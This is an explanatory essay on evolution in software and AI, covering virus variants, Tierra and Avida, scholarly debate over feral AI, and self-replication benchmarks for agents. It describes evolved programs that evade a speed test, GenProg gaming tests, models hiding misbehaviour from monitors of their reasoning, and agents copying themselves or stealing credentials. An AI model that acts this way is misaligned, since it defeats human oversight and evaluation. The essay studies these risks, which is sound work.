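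Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, tested the belief that software is brittle. They used 22 programs: 14 real-world programs such as the search tool grep, four benchmark programs with unusually thorough tests, and four sorting programs. They randomly copied a piece of code to a new position, deleted a piece, or swapped two pieces. They did this separately to source code, the form programmers write, and to assembly code, a readable form of machine code. A piece was a statement and anything nested inside it in source code, and a single instruction in assembly code. For each program, they made at least 200 different variants with each kind of change.

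A variant counted as "neutral" if it compiled and passed every test in the program's test suite. It could still run more slowly than the original, use more memory, or fail on inputs that the tests did not cover.

On average, 36.8% of the variants were neutral, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. An obvious objection is that weak tests let broken programs through. The researchers tried to limit this by changing only code that the tests actually ran, and they also compared programs with better and worse tests:

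| Programs | Share of code that the tests ran | Neutral variants |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting programs | 100% | 26.7% |
| Benchmark programs | 82–96% | 29.8% |
| Real-world programs | 38% on average | 43.7% |

Weak tests probably inflate the last figure, but about a quarter of the changes were neutral even with complete test coverage. The researchers also examined 35 neutral variants of one sorting program by hand, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal values that did not affect the result, and six did some redundant work. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019), a similar study in another programming language, also concluded that this robustness is an inherent property of software.

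Neutral changes can accumulate too. Schulte and colleagues made successive changes to a sorting program of about 175 instructions and kept only the variants that passed the tests. They ended with 100 working variants, each 250 changes away from the original.

These results are hard to compare with the much lower figure for machine code because the changes were different. Schulte and colleagues moved or removed whole units of code, and the compiler or assembler then built a well-formed program from what remained. A copying error changes the finished file. It can turn one instruction into another or make the processor decode the following instructions incorrectly. The researchers acknowledged that a competent programmer could probably design changes to give almost any level of robustness. Finished files also contain text, images and code that seldom runs, and an error there may do no harm.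 The share of real copying errors that leave a program working could therefore be well above a fraction of a percent, but the experiment does not show that it reaches 36.8%.

The share matters a great deal for how long a population must wait for its first working variant. These are the average waits for a million 100-kilobyte programs that each make one copy a day:

| | TCP's checksum only | With a 32-bit file check as well |
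|---|---|---|
| Any altered copy | 13 days | 150 million years |
| A working variant, if 36.8% of errors are neutral | 34 days | 400 million years |
| A working variant, if 0.5% of errors are neutral | 7 years | 30 billion years |

A working variant is still not an improved one, and without an advantage it can spread only through drift.

However, a neutral change can become useful when conditions change. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each program that passed the original tests. They then ran new tests that exposed the planted bugs. Of the 55,000 variants, 207 fixed at least one bug, or about one in 266, and eight of the 11 programs had at least one such variant. Most of the repairs changed the program somewhere other than the faulty line. The experiment shows that random changes to ordinary software are sometimes improvements,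 but one in 266 is not a general rate of useful mutations, because the researchers had created the problems that the variants solved.

### Accidental variants of computer viruses

Computer viruses and worms have provided a natural experiment for about forty years. A virus, unlike a worm, attaches itself to other files. Both copy themselves on ordinary computers that nobody designed for evolution, and antivirus software removes the copies it recognises. Iliopoulos and colleagues note that attackers created over 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 and that all of these were, as far as the researchers knew, the work of people, but they also describe several variants that arose by accident.

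Random corruption produced one variant of CIH, a virus that infected Windows 95. The corruption changed a part the virus did not need, so the variant could still replicate, but most antivirus scanners no longer detected it. This accident produced heritable variation and very probably selection, since later copies would have carried the change and scanners would have removed fewer of them. Iliopoulos and colleagues do not report how many copies either version left, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

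The second case involved thousands of variants, many more than the first. They arose when an error in Microsoft Word randomly corrupted macro viruses, which are stored in the small scripts, or macros, that a document can contain. Many variants still worked because the original viruses contained instructions for carrying on after an error, so the software that ran the macros often ignored the damaged parts. A variant could survive as long as the single command that copied the virus remained intact.

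This case shows that hardware error rates set only a minimum for variation. Word's bug altered viruses far more often than faulty memory or networks would have, and the checks described above could not have prevented this. A checksum compares the data that arrives with the data the sender supplied. If a program garbles a document before saving it, the checksum is computed from the garbled version, and every later check succeeds. The macro viruses also avoided the problem of brittle code because their error handling made many changes harmless. However, Iliopoulos and colleagues describe no line of macro viruses that accumulated useful changes.

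Viruses also combine with each other. Pinfi, a virus that infects program files, sometimes infected worms, which are also program files. The worm then carried Pinfi to new machines, and Pinfi's code sometimes kept security software from recognising the worm, so the combination helped both to survive. When antivirus software removed the virus from a worm, the cleaned worm could also escape detection. Macro viruses formed hybrids when two of them infected the same document and their macros mixed with each other and with harmless macros.

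Hybrids avoid much of the difficulty with random errors because each part already works. Iliopoulos and colleagues compare them to bacteria, which exchange small segments of DNA. A worm that copies its own infected file also passes on the virus, so the new combination is heritable. Nobody has to plan the combination or make it by hand, so the fourth rung on the ladder of human involvement, people making the changes, can be absent even on ordinary computers.

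Abandoned worms, which Blackmore listed among her candidates, would be a particularly clear test. A worm can keep spreading after its author stops releasing new versions, and any new trait must then have arisen by accident. Suppose an abandoned 100-kilobyte worm remains on 100,000 machines and makes one copy a day on each. At the error rate from the Globus data, it would produce about three altered copies a year. If 36.8% of errors were neutral, about one of those three would work. If only 0.5% were neutral, a working variant would appear about once in 70 years, and most of the infected machines would be gone by then.

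### Why self-scrambling viruses do not adapt

Some virus writers deliberately include code that rewrites each new copy so that it looks different to a scanner but does the same things. This code can produce more variation in a day than hardware errors would in centuries, so such a virus might seem an ideal candidate for evolution.

Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation" and argue that it does not lead to adaptation. Every copy has the same functions, so none is better than another at spreading to new kinds of machine or exploiting a new weakness. If a security company finds a way to recognise the virus by its behaviour, all the copies become vulnerable, whatever they look like.

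The changes in appearance are also not inherited, so by the definitions used here this is variation without heredity. If a scanner misses one copy because of its particular appearance, that copy may survive to produce many others, but the scrambling code gives each of them a new appearance instead of the one that escaped detection. Scanners may therefore remove some copies and miss others in every generation without making the next generation any harder to recognise.

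The accidental CIH variant also changed only in appearance, but it copied the altered bytes exactly, so its descendants inherited the change that had hidden it from scanners. Iliopoulos and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that viruses cannot differ in reproductive success unless their functions differ. A difference in appearance can also affect survival, and selection can act on it if copies inherit it.

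### Whether any virus has adapted without its author

Iliopoulos and colleagues concluded in 2011 that self-evolving malware "has yet to appear", apart from a hint and some failed attempts. They cite a 1994 review by Eugene Spafford, who examined computer viruses as a possible form of artificial life and found no evolution of new functions. The accidents described above do not contradict these findings, because each was a single change or merger. Cumulative adaptation would require a useful variant to spread and then acquire a second useful change.

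Lack of time does not seem to be the main obstacle. Iliopoulos and colleagues note that a laboratory population of *E. coli* gained the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and they estimate that computer viruses could go through a similar number within weeks. They argue that evolving malware is feasible in principle, but only if its author gives it a way to produce changes that usually leave it working. They think random changes to machine code would not be enough.

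Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares 25 years of malware history to ecological succession, in which one community of species replaces another, as when shrubs and then trees take over an abandoned field. He attributes the appearance of new types of malware, with different ways of spreading, to changes in the computing environment, competition between malicious programs and the response of antivirus companies. This supports the idea that the environment affects which kinds of malware flourish, but it does not show where the new kinds came from. Malware writers who study what has stopped working and write something better would produce the same pattern.

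Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, wrote that viruses and worms can replicate but "are incapable of evolution". He made the remark in passing, without surveying malware, and the CIH variant suggests that "incapable" is too strong. His experiment, however, shows how a self-copying program can evolve on an ordinary operating system once its copies vary enough.

Schmidgall wrote a program that trains a small neural network to reproduce the program's own text. When the network succeeds, the program writes the text to a new file and runs it. At first every copy was identical, so nothing could evolve. He then had each program produce two offspring, with random changes to the size of the network and its learning rate, which controls how much the network adjusts at each step of training. A separate program limited the population to 16 by stopping the oldest whenever a new one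 appeared. Programs that trained faster could reproduce before being stopped, and over 500 programs the average time to make a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41.

Schmidgall wrote no rule to score the programs for speed, but he did decide which settings could change and by how much. His mutations altered numbers and left the code intact, so they could rarely break the copying, and the basic design never changed. Language models, which can rewrite the code itself, are another possible source of variants that still work.

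## Selection: who or what decides which copies survive

Once working variants exist, something must cause some to leave more copies than others. A dog breeder does this by choosing which dogs mate. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, nobody chose which programs multiplied. That depended largely on how the programs affected one another.

### Competition and parasites in Tierra

Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long, by hand. It had three parts. The first found the program's beginning and end and calculated its length. The second reserved a space of that length for an offspring and later set the offspring running. The third copied instructions into the space one at a time. Ray put this ancestor into a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, and its descendants soon filled the block.

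From then on, programs competed for processor time and memory. A scheduler gave each program turns on the processor. When memory was nearly full, a routine that Ray called the reaper deleted programs from the front of a queue. New programs joined at the back, so the oldest were usually deleted first, but a program moved forward each time it made an error. The simulator also changed bits at random.

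Parasites appeared without anyone designing them. They were 45 instructions long and had lost the copying routine, so they could not reproduce alone. A Tierra program finds its routines by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern of instructions, and it can run a neighbour's code but not overwrite it. When a parasite searched for a copying routine, it found a neighbour's and used it to copy itself. A parasite had little more than half as many instructions to copy as its host, so it could reproduce faster, but parasite numbers fell whenever hosts became scarce.

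Resistant hosts appeared next, followed by parasites that could exploit them. Ray tested the resistance by placing a 45-instruction parasite between two resistant hosts, where it made some copies and then died out. When he used the original ancestor as the host instead, host and parasite persisted together.

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copying routine |
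| Parasite | 45 | With a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own routine, which the 45-instruction parasite could not exploit for long |
| Later parasite | 51 | With the resistant host's routine |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | With its own routine, plus processor time taken from parasites |
| Shortest independent program | 22 | With its own routine, in 146 steps where the ancestor needed 839 |

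Ray's settings influenced the direction of evolution. Short programs made more copies per turn when every program got equal turns on the processor, but lost that advantage when he made the turns proportional to program length. Resistance, however, was valuable only because parasites existed, and Ray's code contained no rules about parasites or resistance.

Tierra eventually stops producing anything new, and its populations either stabilize or cycle through the same states. In 1997 Mark Bedau and colleagues applied a statistical measure of evolutionary activity to a similar system and did not find the continuing innovation they saw in natural evolution. Selection without a human judge is therefore possible in a computer, but in worlds this simple it has so far stopped producing novelty.

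### What happens when people choose the reward

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues call selection artificial if it uses a fitness function and natural if it does not, as in Tierra. A fitness function is a written measure of what the researcher wants, such as how far a robot walks before it falls over.

Avida can combine the two. Each program has its own protected memory, which by default prevents parasites like those in Tierra. Experimenters can reward chosen tasks with extra processor time, so a program that performs one of these tasks runs faster and copies itself faster.

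In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used these rewards in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*. They started 50 populations, each with room for 3,600 programs, from an ancestor that could copy itself but not perform any logical operations. They rewarded nine such operations. The two simplest doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and marks where they agree, multiplied the speed by 32.

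EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50 populations the researchers rewarded EQU alone, and it evolved in none of them. In the first 50, the rewards for simpler operations had preserved code that was later useful for performing EQU. The team traced one successful line of descent back to the ancestor and found 111 steps at which the program had changed. Of these, 45 made the program reproduce faster, 48 had no effect and 18 slowed it down. One of the harmful changes came just before EQU appeared, and EQU depended on it.

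The experimenters determined which abilities accumulated by choosing which ones to reward, though they did not pick any individual program or write any of the changes. On the ladder of human involvement, this is human selection of the rewarded traits. Traits not on the list of rewards, such as tolerance of mutations, still evolved.

Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which unlisted traits thwarted the experimenter, Ofria. He wanted to study tolerance of mutations separately from copying speed, so he tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

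Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These programs seemed not to reproduce during the test but copied quickly outside it. He then varied the inputs to match the normal environment, which helped, but programs evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent during normal running and deleting any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

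These programs had no goals and no knowledge of the experiment. Ofria's rule removed programs that copied fast during the test, but programs that copied fast only outside it could survive. The same problem arises in the dispute over AI.

### Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He thinks AI already meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones.

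Hendrycks's proposed mechanism is commercial and military competition. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it has extra options. If it gets better results, other companies will copy its design, even though none of them set out to build a dishonest agent. Competition also pushes companies to remove human checks that take time and money. Once AIs help design their successors, Hendrycks expects changes hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so a human lifetime could contain millions or billions of AI generations.

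Having more options leads to more copies only if the gains from using them outweigh the losses. Suppose that breaking the law would give a design 5% more copies but carried a one in ten chance that regulators would withdraw it before anyone copied it. On average it would leave 0.945 times as many copies as a law-abiding design, so selection would favour the law-abiding one. Hendrycks's conclusion thus depends on how well people detect and punish bad behaviour, and he expects AI to get better at avoiding detection.

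It also depends on what "selfish" means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent successors which happen to be harder to understand. Such a system could be perfectly obedient and have no wish to survive. Hendrycks's critics define the word more narrowly, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

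### Domestication and degrees of Darwinian evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They call an AI agent selfish to the extent that its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Blind selection tends to produce such goals in animals, but dog breeders have often produced meek and obedient animals by killing aggressive dogs or not letting them breed.

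For their general framework, Boudry and Friederich use a scale that Godfrey-Smith developed in a later book than the paper discussed above. Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, and populations can satisfy them to different degrees along several dimensions. Godfrey-Smith calls the clearest cases paradigmatic and the doubtful ones marginal. In a paradigmatic population:

- copying is accurate but leaves some room for mutation;
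- small changes usually have small effects on reproduction, so that a population can improve gradually;
- individuals succeed because of their own traits more than through luck.

An empire is a marginal case, because it can outgrow its rivals without ever clearly reproducing. Boudry and Friederich also class most computer viruses as marginal, since they copy themselves without a source of variation. (The accidental CIH and macro-virus variants are exceptions.)

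They expect AI to be far from paradigmatic. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so lines of descent become tangled, and engineers can replace an entire design in one step. Above all, intelligent people direct both the changes and the selection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already applied the scale to human culture, with mindless copying at one end and deliberate design at the other.

Boudry and Friederich take their test for domestication from biology. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it regains that control. House cats are a borderline case because most of them choose their own mates. AI is domesticated by this test, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making altered copies of itself. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed lethal AI systems,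 as people have bred fighting dogs.

They accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through. He uses the minimal definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, but he takes his evidence about selfishness from wild animals, which evolved under blind selection. The accusation is fair about the biological evidence. It applies less to his example of the agent that must not get caught, because that mechanism works through people's commercial decisions, where the important question is whether they can see what they are choosing.

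The scale cannot settle that question because it shows only how closely a process resembles ordinary evolution, and the resulting traits depend on what is rewarded. Boudry and Friederich's own examples include spaniels and fighting dogs, which breeders produced by the same means. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for resources.

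### Breeders, ecosystems and the loss of control

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on evolvable AI in *PNAS*. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". The researchers distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which the open environment selects. Genetic algorithms fit the breeder scenario, while Tierra fits the ecosystem scenario even though it runs in a closed computer world.

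This distinction is nearly the same as that between domesticated and feral, but the three researchers find it less comforting. Farmers select for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect their power over the animal. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can stay in control because they have more of it. A breeding programme might therefore go well for many generations while gradually weakening the breeders' control.

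In his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, later condensed into a *PNAS* commentary, Boudry replied that greater ability does not make an AI want to escape. People have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. In a magazine version of the essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he wrote that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

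The chess example supports a narrower claim than Boudry needs. A chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it can't improve its chances of winning by doing anything to its operators. An AI agent with access to computers and money could act on its operators in ways that help it succeed. The example shows that skill at a task and resistance to control are separate traits, but not that they stay separate when resistance would help with the task.

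*PNAS* published the commentary in July 2026 along with a response, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), which argued that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, or "phenotype", because nobody will fully understand how they work inside. Tests can easily miss rare disasters. A system that fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without such a failure, but if it then performed a million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times a day. Müller and colleagues add that making a system more useful tends to make it less controllable, which increases the risk.

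Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepted that judging by behaviour carries some risk, but pointed out that breeders have nearly always worked this way. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes or embryos. This is a good answer to the charge that such selection is not real domestication, but a weaker one to the worry about rare failures, because one bad dog does limited damage, while a flawed AI system can be run as a million copies.

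They also disagree about deception. In their original paper, the three researchers wrote that AI systems already show deceptive abilities, which make it harder for people to tell which systems are safe. Boudry answered that language models learn from text that people wrote, so they produce deceptive output where a story would call for it. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, but companies retrain models that deceive. He and Friederich had also argued that an AI that hides selfish aims to pass selection must already have those aims, so its deception cannot explain where they came from.

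Müller and colleagues replied that the origin of deception matters less than its effects. Whether it comes from evolution or training, they argued, it could give AI systems leverage over people, which might help them replicate. Boudry responded that real deception requires an interest in the outcome, as a moth's genes have in the false eyes on its wings, while a language model's future spread does not depend on fooling anyone.

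He is right that selection cannot build up deception unless deception affects reproduction, but deception could affect reproduction even if the AI wanted nothing. Suppose a company trains several models, releases the one its evaluators rate highest, and uses that model's output to train the next generation. Any tendency to mislead evaluators that this training passes on would then help a model leave descendants. Ofria's programs acquired a trait of this kind without having any desires. Companies that train against deception push the other way, but only against the deception they detect.

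Both sides think feral AI would be hard to remove. The three researchers compare containment with antibiotics, because control that isn't completely effective favours whatever is best at evading it. Boudry agrees, but he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems helping the defence. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Those parasites need their hosts, however, so the comparison would be less reassuring if AI systems could keep their own machines running.

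The original paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been under selection in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison. They meant that people had known about the possible routes to a new animal-borne disease and could have limited them with stricter regulation. Boudry doubted that anyone had known all the routes in advance, but by then the dispute was about pandemics rather than whether AI evolves.

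Their reply also invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry thinks the principle covers the dangers of a new technology but leaves out the harm of doing without it, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, as do Müller and colleagues.

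The main remaining question is how close people are to losing control over AI reproduction. The original paper described some current methods as "edging closer" to an ecosystem and gave the Darwin Gödel Machine as the leading example. This system uses a language model to rewrite coding agents, tests the new versions and keeps an archive of them. Boudry pointed out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents become parents. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes without authorisation. They acknowledged that this ability had not evolved but argued that it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

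These pieces of evidence are compatible, because Boudry's concerns who controls reproduction now and theirs concerns something AI systems could do if that control failed. Feral evolution would require more than an ability to copy. The copies would also have to reach new machines faster than people shut them down (an R above 1) and pass on differences that affected their success. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the breeder and ecosystem categories will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns them into measurable thresholds.

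Another disagreement is about time. Boudry thinks selection in the wild might create self-preserving drives after millions of generations. A million generations would take 114 years at one an hour, but less than two years at one a minute. AI might also need fewer generations than animals do. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI will be able to pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. The researchers therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and absolute.

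### Harris's model of self-designing AI

Two mathematical models from 2026 can show which conclusions depend on human control. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each design receives. This allocation is the design's fitness, f.

Harris begins with a result that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If there are no mutations, the average fitness of a population changes in each generation by:

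Δ⟨f⟩ = Var(f) / ⟨f⟩

Here ⟨f⟩ is the average fitness and Var(f) is its variance, which measures how much individuals differ in fitness. Variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls. In the earlier example of programs that made two or three attempts to reach a machine, half the population had a reproduction number of 1.1 and half had 1.2. The average was 1.15 and the variance was 0.0025, so the average would rise by about 0.002 in one generation.

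Mutation adds a second term to the equation, the average difference between offspring and their parents. In animals this term is usually small and negative. In self-designing AI it could be enormous, because a successor might have little in common with the system that designed it. Harris therefore replaces gradual mutation with an endlessly branching tree of designs, in which no design ever recurs. If Qₙₘ is the probability that program m proposes program n as its successor, the amount of each program in the next generation is:

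yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ · fₘ · yₘ(t)

In this model, people control f, so they can refuse to run a proposed design, but they don't control Q, which determines what an AI will propose. Fitness therefore need not rise. If each AI proposes only one successor, and every successor is slightly worse than the last, fitness can sink towards zero because people have nothing better to select.

Long-term success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent:

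gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s), as s grows without limit

Zₙ(s) is the total amount of program n's descendants after s generations, so gₙ is the average factor by which the lineage multiplies per generation in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1.5 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's lineage has grown 3-fold and B's has grown 768-fold. Selection therefore favours the program that designs better successors, even if the other program starts with higher fitness.

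Harris proves that fitness will approach its highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and a condition he calls η-locking holds. η-locking is a form of heredity in which every AI has at least a fixed probability, η, of starting a line of descendants just like itself. When a very good design appears, some of its descendants keep its qualities, and they eventually outnumber the rest. A weaker condition, under which each AI has a probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees only that long-run growth will be at least η times the maximum.

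None of these proofs depends on people setting f, so the equations work the same way whether a committee allocates the computing power or programs seize it. Human control does affect the answer to Harris's question of what the fittest AI would be like. If people allocate computing power by judgement, an AI can gain fitness both by being capable and by deceiving the judges. A design with a real value of 6 that adds 3 by deception would receive more computing power than an honest design with a value of 8. Harris shows that if the two contributions add up, evolution will select for both.

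He suggests basing reproduction on well-defined computational tasks, because flattery and deception can't influence an objective measure. But programs can still exploit flaws in the measure itself. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair system called GenProg, which used evolution to fix a faulty sorting program. An automated test checked only whether the output was in the right order, and GenProg passed it with a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted.

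If people no longer set f, an AI's fitness would depend on how well it gained computing power, for example by earning money or breaking into machines. The population could still move towards the highest reachable fitness, but there would be no particular reason for fitness to correlate with human benefit. Harris cannot say how likely this is because his model assumes human control from the start. The model also leaves out any ability of AIs to communicate with each other or to adjust their designs in response to what people do.

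### Lo and Zhao's model of dependence on people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a case in which human control weakens. In the model, an AI copy is either aligned, spending some of its resources on helping people, or self-directed, spending all of them on its own replication. Helping people therefore reduces a copy's own replication. If all AIs share the benefits of a thriving human population, self-directed copies will outcompete aligned ones.

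Alignment can pay for itself as a kind of insurance. Copies of the same AI share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many of them at once. If people repair the aligned copies first, a lineage with more aligned copies will recover better. The lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

E[ln(a · x + (1 − a) · z)]

Here a is the share of aligned copies, x and z are the numbers of offspring that an aligned and a self-directed copy leave, and E is the average over good and bad generations. For an example with invented numbers, suppose that self-directed copies leave 2 offspring in a normal generation and aligned copies leave 1.5. In one generation out of five there is a shared failure, after which aligned copies leave 1 and self-directed copies leave 0.1. The long-run results are:

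| Share of aligned copies | Growth per generation, if only people can make repairs | Growth per generation, if self-directed copies can mostly repair themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.70 |
| 71% | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| 100% | 1.38 | 1.38 |

In the last column, self-directed copies leave 0.9 offspring instead of 0.1 after a failure. This change removes the advantage of helping people, even though people repair the aligned copies just as before.

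Lo and Zhao find two thresholds of this kind when people provide only repairs. Selection favours unaligned copies if people are too poor at identifying which copies are aligned, even when AI cannot repair itself. It also favours them if AI is too good at repairing itself, even when people identify aligned copies perfectly. People may also lose the incentive to check, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits.

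When evaluation is imperfect, weak penalties leave self-direction advantageous, and very strong ones can make it worthwhile to fake compliance or evade control. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. If people establish alignment through restrictions and later remove them, alignment gradually disappears unless people reward it in another way.

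These results describe an imagined population, and nobody has measured the quantities that would place real AI systems above or below the thresholds. But they clarify the dispute. The domestication Boudry describes corresponds to the part of the model where AI needs people and people can tell good behaviour from bad. Müller and colleagues fear that breeding for ability will weaken both conditions. In the model, AI can move gradually from domestication to the situation they fear, without any moment of escape.

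### Whether markets, benchmarks and ranking algorithms are human selection

Much of today's selection among AI systems falls between a breeder's choice and competition in Tierra. Markets are the most disputed case. In the original *PNAS* paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that freely available models have many selectors, including users, hobbyists and competitors, and that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry called it breeding by many people at once. Medieval farmers had no central programme either, yet their countless separate choices produced distinct crops and dog breeds.

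On Blackmore's question, Boudry is right. A product that nobody wants does not spread, so people decide which products survive, even if they have no common plan. Charles Darwin called something similar "unconscious selection", in which people who keep their favourite animals change a breed without intending to.

But people can select a trait without knowing it. Boudry argues that many buyers with different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction. This should hold for traits on which tastes differ, but not for a trait that nearly all users reward without meaning to. Boudry himself describes current AI systems as sycophantic, and they could have become so if people tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them. The original paper made a related point, that later users may select for engagement or the ability to get past filters even if the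 company selected for docility. Boudry replied that the people who want those traits are then the breeders. That reasonably describes a criminal who wants an AI to get past filters, but it fits less well when users reward a trait they would reject if they noticed it.

A benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a score, works like the rule in a genetic algorithm. A computer applies it, but people wrote it to get something they wanted, so it counts as human selection for a high score. It may not select for the ability they intended. In another GenProg experiment, for example, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched a file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file, and the scoring code then gave that candidate and its competitors perfect scores. People noticed because they looked at the programs. If nobody looks at the programs, people have still chosen the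 criterion, but they no longer control what it selects.

Whether a ranking algorithm, which orders search results or posts, selects without human involvement depends on where its information comes from. When an algorithm promotes whatever people click on, human behaviour determines what spreads, even though no person approves the result. If software agents did the clicking, downloading and buying, an item could become common without any person having seen it. People would still have written the ranking rule, but a rule such as "promote whatever gets the most requests" does not specify what the successful item should be like. Tierra's reaper similarly followed a rule that a person wrote, but competition determined the outcome.

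## AI agents that copy and rewrite themselves

Computer viruses copy themselves efficiently but rarely produce variants that work better. An AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and carry out long tasks, could in principle do both. It can install software on an unfamiliar machine and can often edit its own code without breaking it.

### What an agent has to copy

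To make a working copy of itself, an agent must gain access to another machine, copy its files there, install the software they need and start the copy. The copy must be able to do the same, or the lineage ends after one generation.

An agent consists of weights (the learned numbers that make up the language model), a harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) and text (including its instructions and any saved notes). Some agents store all three. Others send requests to a model hosted by a company, so they have only the harness and the text to copy.

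The text files that define an agent are much smaller than a model's weights. An Alignment Forum post, *personality self replicators*, puts the files for an agent in OpenClaw, an agent framework, at about 50 kilobytes. The weights in one of the experiments below took up 119 gigabytes, over two million times as much. At 100 megabits per second, moving the weights would take more than two and a half hours, while moving the text would take a few thousandths of a second.

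The lighter kind of agent, which doesn't carry the model's weights, depends on the company that runs the model. The company can close the account that pays for the model, which stops every copy using that account. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports a warning that such agents might steal other people's credentials for commercial AI services. An agent that carries its weights can't be stopped this way, but it needs much more powerful hardware. Both kinds could be replicators, as viruses are, but an agent that never holds the weights can pass on changes only to its harness and its text.

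### Tests on machines the agents could already use

*AI se umí zduplikovat!*, from the Czech site Živě.cz, describes an early experiment in which Chinese researchers gave agents access to a Linux command line and the instruction "replicate yourself". An agent built on a model from Meta succeeded in 50% of trials, and one built on a model from Alibaba succeeded in 90%. One agent shut itself down when it restarted the computer to try to fix a fault.

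Researchers at Fudan University extended this work to 32 AI systems in 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent, whose model had 32 billion parameters (weights), succeeded in 70% of attempts. The agents in these tests had direct access to the place where the copy would go, so the tests measured their ability to install a copy, not to spread.

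RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, covers more of the replication process. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, involve obtaining resources, extracting model weights from where they are stored, installing a copy and keeping it running. The researchers tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the steps it would require.

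Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families. The scoring was generous because a model passed a task if any one of ten attempts worked, so a model that succeeded in only 7% of single attempts would pass about half the time. RepliBench also scored the tasks separately, and an agent that completes each of four steps half the time will complete all four in a row only once in 16 tries on average.

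### Palisade's chain of copies

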